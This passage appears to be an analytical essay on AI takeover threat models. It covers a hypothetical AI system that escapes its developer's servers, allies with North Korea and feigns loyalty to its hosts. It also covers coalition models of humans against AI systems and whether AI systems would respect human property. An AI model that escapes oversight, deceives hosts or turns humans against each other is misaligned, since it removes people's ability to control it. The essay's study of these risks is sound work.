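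The forecasts behind the scenarios have changed too. When *AI 2027* came out, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. Its revised forecasting model also makes a very fast takeoff from automated research to superintelligence less likely. The speed of the takeoff probably matters more to this question than its date, because it affects how long AI systems would need human partners.

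### Is an escape to North Korea a failure of alignment or of politics?

Barnett and one of his critics have argued about a case much like Agent-4's, in which an AI system escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea. The critic regards this as a technical failure of alignment, because OpenAI presumably did not want the system to escape and so must have failed to build one that would stay. The problem would not arise if developers could easily avoid serious misalignment. Ending all human conflicts would also solve it, since the system would have no hostile country to join, but the critic thinks that might be considerably harder.

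Barnett replied that an AI system aligned with North Korea is aligned with someone Americans would rather it did not serve, which does not make it misaligned in any general sense. North Koreans would have the same problem if OpenAI built a system that served the United States and not North Korea. He asked how anyone could tell whether the escape was a technical or a political failure. He also asked whether the critic had tools or independent agents in mind. The critic granted that politics might solve the problem too, and explained that the systems would be powerful enough to speed up research greatly and would probably run autonomously, though a company would still legally control them.

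Both answers can help explain the escape, which requires a system willing to leave and a government willing to take it in. But Barnett too quickly infers that a system allied with North Korea is aligned with it. A system that shared the North Korean government's aims would presumably remain loyal after a victory. A system that only needed computers and protection would look the same to its hosts until it had somewhere better to go. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 promises to serve each host's national interest while pursuing its own interests. North Koreans would have good reason to care which kind of system they had, even if an American general might not.

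### Would human groups hold together?

The critic thought the outcome would depend on whether human groups formed a cartel, agreeing not to undercut each other when selling their labor, or allied separately with different groups of AI systems. An AI system that had just escaped would need things only people could supply, such as electricity, repairs and legal protection. If humans sold these only on common terms, they could demand a great deal in return.

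Suppose that a safe home is worth 100 to an escaped AI system, and that any of ten governments could provide one but would lose 5 by doing so. Acting together, the governments could demand almost 100 in return. If they competed, each would accept 6 rather than let another government have the deal, and they would undercut each other until the AI system had to give only slightly more than 5.

The critic doubted that a complete cartel would form. In Veld's scenario, the United States tries to hold one together with threats and rewards. It expels diplomats from, and restricts trade with, countries that host Agent-4. It also offers to divide 15 percent of its AI computing power among governments that let American auditors inspect their large data centers. Its closest allies get votes on the most important decisions about AI. Many governments still refuse, because accepting would leave them dependent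 on the United States.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, offer a mathematical model of why groups with a common opponent fail to unite. Their players are two human movements, not AI systems. One movement wants to stop AI from replacing people, and the other wants companies to deploy AI without such limits. The first is divided into m equal parts. The second has s times as much total strength and is divided into n equal parts. They fight a series of battles, one part against one part, and the first movement wins each battle with probability

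p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

Each victory moves the front one step into the loser's territory. The first movement wins the war if it gets n steps ahead before it falls m steps behind. Writing x for sm/n, its chance of winning the war is

q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ)

as long as x is not exactly 1, in which case the chance is m / (m + n).

The main result is that against a sufficiently strong opponent, the first movement does best when it is completely united, and its chance of winning falls towards zero as it splits into more parts. For example, against a united opponent three times as strong, it has a 25 percent chance if united, 16 percent in two parts and 11 percent in three. But against an opponent half as strong and split into ten parts, dividing in two raises the movement's chance from 95 to 99 percent, because it can then survive an unlucky defeat.

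Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would agree to unite. Uniting costs each member c immediately and brings a benefit b in every future period if the movement wins. Any member can veto it. A member refuses if

(b/c) × (q when united − q when divided) / (eʳ − 1) < 1

where r measures impatience. Against the united opponent three times as strong, joining two parts together raises the chance of victory by about 8.7 percentage points. If b equals c, the left side is about 1.74 for a member who discounts the future by 5 percent per period, so that member agrees. For one who discounts it by 20 percent, it is 0.44, and that member refuses.

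The model also predicts that members will refuse if they underestimate how much defeat would harm them, expect to benefit from the other side's victory, or think the result is certain either way. Park and Tegmark illustrate this with cases such as the wars against Napoleon and an anti-littering campaign, founded by packaging companies, that drew environmentalists' attention away from packaging. They chose cases that fit the model, so these do not test it very well.

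A government that hosts an escaped AI system might be making several of these mistakes at once. It gets help immediately, the danger comes later, and its leaders may assume the danger will mostly affect their enemies. But in the model, no part of either movement can switch sides or make a separate peace, as members of mixed coalitions could.

One can also use this simple model to see whether divisions among AI systems would help humans, by putting AI systems in the opponent's place, though Park and Tegmark do not do so. Suppose that the AI systems are all hostile to humans and three times as strong, and that humans are in two parts. Humans have a 16 percent chance against a united opponent, but only 10 percent if the AI systems split into two blocs, because each bloc is still stronger than the part it faces and the AI side can now survive an extra defeat. If the AI systems split into ten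 blocs, humans' chance rises to 64 percent.

### Would AI systems leave human property alone?

Barnett thinks AI systems would have little reason to take everything from humans even if they could. They could become much richer than people by selling their work, so a violent takeover would bring losses and risks for a small gain. He grants that weak humans would be easy to defeat, but argues they would also pose no threat. He compares them to a minimum-wage worker, whom Jeff Bezos doesn't need to rob to protect his position.

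Barnett also argues, much as Hanson did, that theft would endanger the AI systems' own property, and that those that owned the most would lose the most. Like Assadi, he expects AI systems to become obsolete too. He points out that societies do not seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they might be next. AI systems might likewise see humans as the first in a long series of generations.

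In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi calls secure property a focal point in a coordination game, meaning a rule that people follow because they expect others to. Secure property does not depend on affection, shared values, a balance of power or even direct trade, so it could still protect humans who lived entirely off their investments.

One critic asked Barnett to imagine many AI systems slowly taking over the economy, obeying laws only as far as other AI systems enforced them, and caring about humans roughly as much as humans care about flies. In this scenario, human labor would be almost worthless, and mining cities for raw materials would be much more profitable. The critic had the impression that weaker groups in history had done badly in similar situations, even when the stronger group was politically divided or partly allied with them. The critic asked which part of the comparison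 Barnett rejected.

Barnett replied that people would still have leverage because they owned capital and could set up pensions and other sources of income in advance. He argued that even AI systems that did not care about human welfare would have reason to uphold a uniform and predictable legal system, including laws that entitled humans to an income, if they benefited from that system. He added that partial alignment would also help.

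This is a good answer to the claim that people must work to keep a place in the economy, since pensioners already live on past savings and transfers. It is less convincing about colonial history. Settlers in North America protected each other's land titles in court while taking native land, so a legal system can reliably protect insiders while offering outsiders very little. Most people also hope to live past 80, which gives them a personal reason to protect the old, but no AI system will ever become human. AI systems could therefore consider it much safer to rob humans than to rob anyone who is obsolete, since they might become obsolete themselves.

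The argument also depends on AI systems having property rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that under current law, humans and AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other. Barnett's protection would work only after governments changed the law and AI systems came to trust it.

When Filan put Assadi's argument to Lifland, Lifland doubted that AI systems would always expect better ones to replace them, because intelligence has limits. Filan answered that reaching those limits might take ages. Lifland then imagined a fast takeoff in which a few governments, or a single company, gained control of everything that came later. Their decisions would matter more than the laws of any later society of AI systems. He accepted that slower takeoffs were plausible, and Barnett's argument is stronger in those, because many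 generations of AI systems would have to live with each other. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* has no rival and no reason to expect one. A reader commenting on Veld's scenario in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* noted that Consensus-1's own robotic police would enforce ownership rights. If so, property would be only as secure as Consensus-1 wanted.

Even if AI systems obeyed the law perfectly, humans could end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Suppose humans and AI systems each start with half, and human wealth doubles every two years while AI wealth doubles every year. After ten years, humans would be 32 times richer but would own only 3 percent of the total. Barnett objects to calling such a future a catastrophe without making clear that everyone in it is much richer than today. One critic replied that nearly everything they cared about depended on what happened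 to resources beyond Earth. The critic would consider AI control of most of those resources about as bad as a violent takeover. Humans might also find a small share hard to keep. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover with David Duvenaud*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how people could lose their economic and political leverage, and eventually their property rights, without any sudden takeover.

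### If the sequence stops partway

Mixed sides would have serious consequences even if AI systems never made a deal at humans' expense. If the AI systems stayed loyal, the humans who won could be a whole country or, as in the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, just the few people who controlled the best systems. The prospect of winning could also make leaders take risks that are bad for humanity as a whole. The president in *AI 2027* expects his country to win the race, so he refuses a pause that would have made people in both countries safer.

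AI could make war between human groups more likely. Barnett himself says that AI might cause wars by speeding up the development of powerful weapons, and that a world war with robot armies would make him fear for his own life. Governments might also go to war more readily if they could send robots instead of soldiers. Misaligned AI systems could benefit from hostility between humans. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate their chance of taking over at 10 percent, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other.

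Rapid progress in AI could also give a country a reason to attack before it falls too far behind. Goldstein's bargaining model applies to two countries as well. Suppose they are evenly matched and dispute something worth 100, a fifth of which would be destroyed in a war. Fighting now is then worth 40 to each. If one country expects its chance of winning to fall to 20 percent next year, fighting then would be worth only 16 to it and 64 to its opponent. The opponent would therefore concede no more than 36 to avoid the later war, which is less than the declining country can expect from fighting now. The opponent could prevent the attack by promising a larger share in advance, but only if the declining country believed that its opponent, and the AI systems its opponent relied on, would keep the promise.
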